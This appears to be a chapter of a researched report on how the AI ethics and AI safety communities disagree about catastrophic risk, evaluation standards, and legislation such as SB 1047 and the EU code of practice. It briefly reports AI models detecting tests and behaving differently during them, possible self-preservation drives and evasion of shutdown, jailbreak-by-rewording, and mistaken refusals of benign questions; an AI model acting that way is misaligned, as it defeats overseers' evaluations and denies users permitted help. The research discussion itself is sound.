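To find out why experts disagree so much about AI catastrophe, Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He got 111 responses (about 10%). The answers fell into two clusters. Some people saw AI as a tool that its users can control, and others saw it as an agent that may escape control. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

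| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Everyone else's responses are more informative. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a person can think the warnings are exaggerated and still want somebody to work on the problem.

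Field suggests that doubt about the danger may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21% of respondents had good or fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the argument that machines will tend to protect themselves. In the abstract, Field wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

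The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Worry about AI could easily lead people to learn about safety research, rather than the reverse. A researcher who fears that machines will escape control has more reason to read about it than one who considers the idea science fiction. A person's job can also produce both the knowledge and the worry. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship program, which Field also attended and which paid for the survey. If all seven knew about scalable oversight and believed that turning off an AI might fail, excluding them would raise agreement among the people who knew the term from 15% to about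 21%. That is still well below 41%, but with only about 19 people left in the group, the difference could be due to chance.

Field also ran an experiment, which better separates cause from effect. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a Wired article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the warnings clearly changed people's beliefs. This is only weak evidence against Field's explanation, because each participant read for less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past the reading. A fair test would give doubters weeks to study the arguments.

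### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues came close to running that test in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In an earlier forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other, and some readers had blamed a lack of serious discussion. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

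The Forecasting Research Institute chose two groups of 11 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The first group, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk below 1%. The institute expected the second group, safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the second group. Because the institute selected for disagreement, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general.

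The first group, which the report calls "skeptics", doubted the danger of AI but still expected it to become highly capable. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group's median was 88%.

The doubters first read a series of essays on the case for concern. The two groups then debated on a private forum and met in pairs every two weeks for video calls. During the calls, they had to summarize each other's views. Experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency answered questions in three sessions. The median doubter spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median worried participant.

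The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Estimated chance by 2100 | Doubters | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The debate itself brought the two sides little closer. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out, not because of the doubters' arguments. Five doubters raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

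Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. In a final survey, members of each group summarized the other side's best arguments much as that side had. This is better evidence against Field's explanation than his own experiment is, because the doubters had spent weeks studying the case for concern and still didn't accept it.

Such stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in similar projects. Asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

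### Which questions explained the gap?

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events before 2030 that might change people's estimates of the risk. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four questions. They estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organization, would find by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On average, though, the answer would do little to narrow the gap between two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would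 grow to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Their combined estimate of the chance that METR would find them was 22%, so the expected gap is a little under 22 points, about one point less than before.

Progress in mathematics would have narrowed the gap even less. The median estimate of the chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030 was 10% in the worried group and 20% among the doubters, but neither group expected such a result to change its view of the risk much. An advance like the proofs of 2026 could therefore surprise both groups without bringing their views closer together.

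The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years at 40%, and the doubters put it at 30%. They differed mainly on timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the doubters by 2450. Several doubters considered even a 1% risk of extinction alarmingly high.

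The two groups also reasoned differently about unprecedented events. The doubters thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely steps, while the worried group thought survival would. If extinction requires five independent steps with a 30% chance each, the risk is about 0.2%, but if survival requires five independent steps with an 80% chance each, the risk is about 67%. New facts about AI can change the numbers in either calculation, but they may not settle which calculation to use.

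The details may be unreliable, because nobody has shown that people can forecast such things accurately. One question was about two incidents before 2030 in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that such incidents would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37%. When the organizers asked for an hour's thought, the figure was 17%.

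### What could rival forecasters agree on?

In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why a middle ground between two rival AI forecasts was hard to find. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project had called its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" because it expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. Later in 2025, the two sides tried something easier than agreeing on a number.

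Yet members of both teams had met at a workshop in July and spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the teams together and drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement has eleven points, some of which the table combines. "Strong AGI" here means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

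| Subject | What both teams accepted | What they still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether companies can build it by automating research, or need slow feedback from the real world |
| Test scores | AI will soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this says about real jobs |
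| Reliability and dates | In 2029 AI may still fail at booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not exist yet | How soon such failures will end |
| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger will follow quickly |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
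| Critical systems | Current AI must not control them by itself | Whether people could safely hand over control later |
| Oversight | Companies should accept audits and disclose safety measures, and governments need their own experts | No dispute stated |
| Spread through the economy | Generally good | How fast it will happen |
| Secret, rapid self-improvement | Dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improvement can lead to superintelligence |

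The agreement on policy is the most useful part, since a legislator can require audits without deciding whose predictions about 2035 are right. The agreement on alignment is also substantive. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, which is close to what safety researchers have said for years.

Some of the agreement about dates has already broken down. In the statement, all the authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of that year. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project was giving roughly even odds of strong AGI before 2028, and AI systems had solved major open problems in mathematics. The statement also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor admitting that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves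 recursive self-improvement, meaning that it builds ever better versions of itself.

The statement leaves the quarrel between ethics and safety unsettled, because none of its eleven points deals with discrimination, surveillance or the exploitation of workers. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would also reject its premise that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. The statement does show that people with opposite expectations can write a policy list together if each side takes the other's forecast seriously enough to discuss it.

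### Do these surveys measure trust?

None of these surveys measures trust between the communities, which would require asking ethicists, safety researchers and skeptics whether they consider one another honest, competent and open to evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest when they asked participants at the end of their project how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the 11 doubters said they were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. In the worried group, six were satisfied and three were not. However, the organizers had chosen people partly for being collaborative, and moderators stepped in when discussions became combative. People who know each other only through angry posts would probably give worse ratings.

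The project also asked participants whose change of mind would affect their own estimates. The median worried participant would put the risk at 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, and at about 32% if they didn't. The median doubter's estimate wouldn't change in either case. One doubter explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The doubters would respond most to a change of mind among superforecasters, who made up most of their group. The worried group would also respond to superforecasters, but less than to alignment researchers.

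These answers measure trust in people's judgment, not their honesty. A doubter can consider an alignment researcher sincere and still ignore the researcher's forecast. Surveys of belief give some indirect evidence about honesty. Roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents see a substantial chance of catastrophe, so it is hard to argue that only people selling AI or raising money could believe in one. So many respondents doubt the danger that doubt can't be mainly a way to sell books, either. But a survey of AI researchers in general can't show what Gebru's colleagues think of Yudkowsky's, or whether eight weeks of moderated calls would improve their opinion.

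## Has the split held back shared standards for evaluating AI?

People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become could still agree on how to test it. Ethicists, safety researchers and skeptics have written several papers together about testing, and researchers in ethics and safety share many doubts about existing tests, but they still have no common standard. Officials in Europe and Britain have put tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control ahead of tests for discrimination, and the split may have made that easier. But company secrecy, immature methods and changes of government better explain the lack of shared standards.

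### How does each community test a system?

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring software to get a yearly bias audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software picks 30% of the women and 50% of the men, the women's ratio is 0.6. Employers must publish the ratios, but the city sets no passing mark.

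Ethicists also want to assess a system together with the people and institutions that use it, which they call sociotechnical evaluation. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. Researchers can check a model's facts by reading its answers, but they have to study users to find out whether people believe a false answer, and the wider system in which people share it to find out how it spreads. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with it.

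Safety researchers use dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether a model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it. Some consist of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. Others measure whether novices do better at a risky task with the model's help, or whether an AI agent can copy itself to another computer. The results can affect what companies release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safety researchers also rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do things its developer has forbidden.

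Skeptics question whether either kind of test measures what it is said to measure, a property researchers call construct validity. In 2021 Deborah Raji, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and two colleagues criticized tests of "general" ability on these grounds. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues extend the criticism to generative AI as a whole. They want researchers to borrow methods from the social sciences, which have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. A team would define "fairness" or "harm" before writing test questions. People with different views could then debate the definition openly, which is more useful than debating a score.

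The communities can use the same methods to design their tests. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists the choices involved in designing a test, such as the type of task, how long the test lasts and how to score the answers. It applies the same list to a hypothetical test of fairness and to three real tests of biological threats.

### What does a 95% refusal rate mean?

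Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of the harmful requests on a test. An ethicist would ask whom the refusals protect. If 95% of the requests are in English and the rest in Zulu, the chatbot could refuse 96% of the English requests and only 76% of the Zulu ones and still average 95%. They would also check what the chatbot refuses by mistake, such as a gay teenager's question about health. But an audit of ordinary requests could easily miss what a determined attacker can get the chatbot to do.

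A red-teamer would keep rewording one forbidden request. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. This is a much better guide to the danger from a patient criminal than the 95% figure, but it is no guide to the teenager's case. Both testers would be interested in the gap between languages, which the ethicist sees as unequal protection and the red-teamer sees as a weakness to exploit.

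A skeptic would question whether refusals measure safety at all, since a chatbot might apologize and then give dangerous instructions anyway, or answer a question about poisons with nonsense. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 tests and found that researchers often confuse test scores with real-world harm. Halving a toxicity score, for example, does not necessarily halve the harm. This criticism is correct, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model next week.

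Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are. If, in every million conversations, 1,000 people ask for hateful text and one asks for help with a biological weapon, a chatbot that refuses 95% of both kinds of request would produce hateful text 50 times per million conversations and help with the weapon once in 20 million. Helping with the weapon even once could kill many people, so testers also need to measure severity. Only 36 of the 210 tests distinguished degrees of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

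Ethicists tend to point to common harms and safety researchers to rare disasters. A test that reported the frequency and severity of harms separately would give each group the number it needs, though they would still disagree about how much weight to give each number.

### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety tests measure anything besides a model's general ability. If they don't, a company can raise its "safety" score just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Several of the researchers, including Dan Hendrycks, worked at the Center for AI Safety, so the criticism came from within the safety community.

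Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a capabilities score, which combined each model's results on a dozen general tests. Then they checked whether the models that ranked high on capabilities also ranked high on safety. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, 0% that they were unrelated, and a negative figure that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. They considered a correlation below 40% low.

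| Test | What a high score is supposed to mean | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists attacks written by people | −31.4% |
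| BBQ Ambiguous | Doesn't fall back on stereotypes when facts are missing | −37.3% |
| WMDP Biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests closely tracked general ability. Most of the bias tests did not, which should please ethicists because it suggests that developers can't expect bias to disappear as models improve. Tests of alignment, a core concern of safety researchers, tracked general ability more closely. But Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation with general ability doesn't prove a test is good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

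A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. If a chatbot gives fewer false medical answers, its users are safer even if the improvement came from general ability. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that better models won't solve by themselves. That is sensible advice for dividing up research money, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot still needs to know how often it is wrong.

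In 2025 Ren and others followed their own advice with MASK, a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. It checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Other tests have been slower to improve. In the 2026 review by Yu and colleagues, 79% of the tests scored safety only as pass or fail, and 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance.

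### What have they produced together?

Safety researchers and ethicists have a common interest in independent testing. Someone looking for racist answers and someone looking for bomb instructions both have to break a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading companies' terms prohibited outside tests of most sensitive flaws, and that some companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Co-author Reid Southen, an artist, had lost access to the image generator Midjourney while he and Gary Marcus were testing whether it copied stills from films.

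The paper proposes that AI companies make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, companies could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies. The co-authors include Arvind Narayanan and specialists in breaking models' safeguards. Companies have not adopted these promises industry-wide, and two years later some of the same researchers still described legal protection as "essential".

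In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. They wanted a standard report, company programs that accept more than security bugs, and a way to pass a report on to every developer it concerns. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues turned the proposal into a free tool. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that one had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three accepted anonymous reports. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies often had to fill in a separate form for each.

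FLARE-AI accepts reports of any AI flaw, from security holes to biased decisions. Reporters say whether the flaw has already hurt anyone and whether someone with bad intentions could exploit it, and then see only the relevant questions. They can send the result to several developers and databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and several organizations have promised to connect their own systems. This is the most practical result of the joint work so far, but the team has not yet measured whether it leads more people to report flaws. The team describes flaw reporting for AI as "not working at present" and decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software.

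Weidinger and colleagues, including Raji, Margaret Mitchell and researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, wrote a research agenda for evaluating AI. They argue that evaluators should measure how systems perform in real use, keep revising their measures, and build institutions with enough money and authority to do the work. They take car safety as a model. The car industry at first blamed drivers for accidents, and regulators only later asked whether cars protected people in a crash. European rules eventually covered pedestrians and cyclists too. A standard can therefore start by protecting one group of people and add others later, which would be one way to combine the two communities' concerns. The agenda does not include a test for companies to adopt.

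The largest joint project is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Bengio led 96 experts on the first full edition (Bengio, 2025). Raji, Sayash Kapoor and Longpre were among the writers, and Narayanan and the sociologist Alondra Nelson were senior advisers alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The chapter on malfunctions covered bias immediately before loss of control, and other chapters dealt with privacy, copyright and the environment. The experts admitted that they still disagreed on major questions, but they described the evidence together. They made no policy recommendations, so governments received a common account of the risks but no testing standard.

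For the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" from the most capable models. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as separate subjects, saying they wanted to complement broader assessments such as one by a new United Nations scientific panel. Raji was no longer among the writers, but Kapoor, Narayanan and Nelson remained, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had studied the divide between the fields, joined. Roytburg and Miller's complaint that the report neglects bias fits this edition much better than the first. The narrowing looks more like the division of labor at Bletchley than a quarrel, and it has the same weakness.

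### Which risks belong in the European code?

The dispute over the European Union's code of practice is the clearest example of what can be lost with a narrower list. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Independent experts drafted the code to explain how to comply, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of their working groups. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to show that they are obeying the law.

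The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had moved risks to fundamental rights to a separate list that companies could choose whether to consider. Civil rights groups protested, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act.

Each side could cite the Act's definition of systemic risk. The definition includes harm to fundamental rights, which supports the critics, but it also requires the risk to be specific to highly capable models, and even a simple program can discriminate. The critics can reasonably reply that if thousands of employers build their hiring software on the same powerful model, one bias can affect applicants at all of them, which no simple program at a single company could do.

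The final code, from July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, but each company makes the first judgment about whether its model poses any. The code therefore doesn't ensure that every signatory will test for discrimination, as it does for biological weapons risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

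The split probably contributed to this outcome. Safety researchers could offer tests to run on a model before its release, while ethicists often need to see how a particular employer or agency uses it. If the two communities had developed a joint test for discrimination in general-purpose models, the drafters would have found it harder to make assessing that risk optional. But companies were lobbying for a less demanding code and might have opposed the extra work even if such a test had existed.

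### What happened to the safety institutes?

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit to test advanced models. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the government in effect chose the subjects of AI safety researchers over those of AI ethicists.

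The American change hurt both communities. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the US institute's research partners dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. In October 2026 the center's name changed again, with "AI" replaced by "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term.

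No public evidence suggests that safety researchers asked either government to drop work on bias. The separation between the fields may have made the British decision easier, because ministers could cut one subject without disrupting the other. It explains little about the American decision, because an institute that combined both subjects would have been just as vulnerable to an administration that disliked both the words "safety" and "fairness".

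### Would standards exist without the split?

The split is probably not the main obstacle, since neither community has settled many standards of its own. New York's ratio is simple and widely understood, but it applies to hiring, not to a chatbot that answers any question. Safety tests use different definitions and scales, and even organizations that collect reports of security flaws sort them into incompatible categories.

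Yu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the split matters. They found that safety tests rarely cover harms to vulnerable groups, which ethicists have documented well. Only five of the 210 tests covered known problems that safety evaluators usually overlook. But these overlooked problems also include technical ones that nobody quarrels about, such as models that fail when real data differ from their training data. So the gap may reflect the same indifference that shows in the two fields' papers.

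Even if ethicists and safety researchers agreed on every definition, company secrecy could still keep them from checking the results. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers met only 25% of the criteria in an outside assessment of how openly they enforced their policies and evaluated their models. No company had published an evaluation of its safeguards that outsiders could reproduce. Longpre and colleagues later found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have the same flaw.

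The methods are also immature. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often detect tests and behave differently during them, so a dangerous ability can go undetected before release. The same problem could spoil a test for bias. Testing has also become expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of a broad set of tests on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 for access to commercial models and took 20,000 hours on advanced chips, even though two companies waived their fees. Researchers can't agree on a lasting standard if the next generation of models makes it obsolete or if few researchers can afford to run its tests.

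A change of government can undo years of work. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common testing rules. The two governments had just promised at least one joint test. Less than a year later, both institutes were changing their missions.

These obstacles suggest that the split has influenced what companies test for more than whether reliable standards exist. Better relations between the communities might have kept discrimination on the mandatory European list, but they would not have given outsiders access to the companies' files or stopped models from recognizing a test.

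### Who is writing the American standards?

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Axios' Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms less respectfully, as instructions to companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

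The accord had no deadlines until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies then accepted:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
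| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline. The word "internal" matters more, because it lets each company write its own minimum standards, so six companies could pass audits that have little in common. Each company also hires its own auditor, who has a reason not to upset the client. Longpre and colleagues warned about this conflict of interest in 2024, arguing that evaluators chosen by a company can't replace independent ones.

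The White House describes the controls in terms close to safety researchers' concerns. It wants companies to "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas" and make sure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The announced commitments don't mention discrimination, workers or the people affected by automated decisions. They also don't mention protection for uninvited testers, which ethicists and safety researchers had requested together.

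A government task force negotiated the dates with the companies. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. None of the four comes from AI ethics or AI safety research. The task force is supposed to prevent "overregulation" and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Kupor also used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders finance the campaign for light regulation, though his former job is weaker evidence of what he will ask for now than the task force's assignment.

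Safety researchers employed by the six companies may well help write the internal standards, and outside researchers may advise them. But companies and officials will decide whose advice to follow, and the announced commitments don't require them to publish the resulting standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding. If it does, the standards that companies write for themselves by January could become the starting point for the law.

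## Have the communities backed the same laws?

Ethicists and safety groups have worked together to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they have seldom campaigned together to pass a law. The divide between them may have weakened the campaign for California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. However, industry lobbying and the governor's veto better explain the bill's defeat.

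Support letters are useful evidence because organizations choose whether to sign them. A missing signature is harder to interpret, because the organization may have disagreed with the letter, never seen it, or had nobody working on the subject.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

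The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and the California branch of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. Encode doesn't belong clearly to one camp. Sneha Revanur founded it as a student in 2020 to fight a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the AI skeptic Gary Marcus supported the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom to support it. After Wiener softened the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

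OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, made the distraction claim, complaining that the bill dealt with hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses.

The best-known ethics institutes were not among the sponsors. Many civil rights advocates were more interested in another California bill that year, AB 2930, which would have regulated automated decisions about jobs and other important matters but never reached the governor.

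Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a system was used for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting. Ethicists often make this second point, so a letter of support from leading ethicists might have made the veto more awkward.

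But Newsom probably would not have signed a bill about high-risk uses instead. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7 as too broad. The California Labor Federation had sponsored that bill to restrict employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. The two vetoes suggest that he disliked strict rules for business, whether they came from safety groups or unions. In his SB 1047 veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

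### A weaker bill becomes law

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Encode and the Economic Security Project's California branch sponsored the new bill, as they had SB 1047, this time with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

The two bills had the same author, went to the same governor and had mostly the same organizers. They differed mainly in what they required of companies. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It has no mandatory audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed it before Newsom decided whether to sign it, but several business associations still opposed it.

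This was a real but limited victory for safety groups. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI who works mainly on catastrophic risk, describes SB 53 as deliberately light. He notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones plan in general terms. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Newsom signed two more AI bills in September 2026, and neither contained the "kill switch" from SB 1047.

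New York narrowed its RAISE Act in much the same way. Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken it, while more than 150 parents wrote asking her to sign it unchanged. She signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The changes removed the ban on dangerous releases but gave New York's Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules.

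Both laws are about catastrophic risk, so they did little for ethicists. An institute that works on biased hiring software had no strong reason to assign its few staff to either campaign, even if it trusted the sponsors.

### The Senate's vote in July 2025

Ethicists had much more to lose from preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 a House committee approved a budget provision that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. The provision would have covered laws against discrimination as well as laws meant to prevent catastrophes.

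Five days later, 141 organizations opposed the ban in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress. The signatories included DAIR and Data & Society from AI ethics, and Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) from the safety side. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Greenpeace also signed. Most of the letter's examples were present harms, such as biased medical decisions, deepfakes and chatbots that encouraged children to hurt themselves, but it also mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories expected to disagree about other parts of the budget package, but wrote that on this provision "we are united".

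AI Now also opposed the ban on state laws, though it didn't sign. Its directors, Kak and Myers-West, said the ban would protect the industry's worst companies while leaving workers and children exposed. They described those laws as reasonable, targeted and easy to administer.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, but the coalition's victory had been uncertain until shortly before the vote. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, had agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and people's images and likenesses. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that this version had momentum until Blackburn backed out and joined the Democrats. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the ban, so the count greatly exaggerates how many senators had opposed the idea.

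Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety advocates had also campaigned against the ban. They probably had more influence on Republican senators than a letter signed by Greenpeace and the SEIU. The coalition helped to keep attention on the issue, but a disagreement among Republicans decided the vote.

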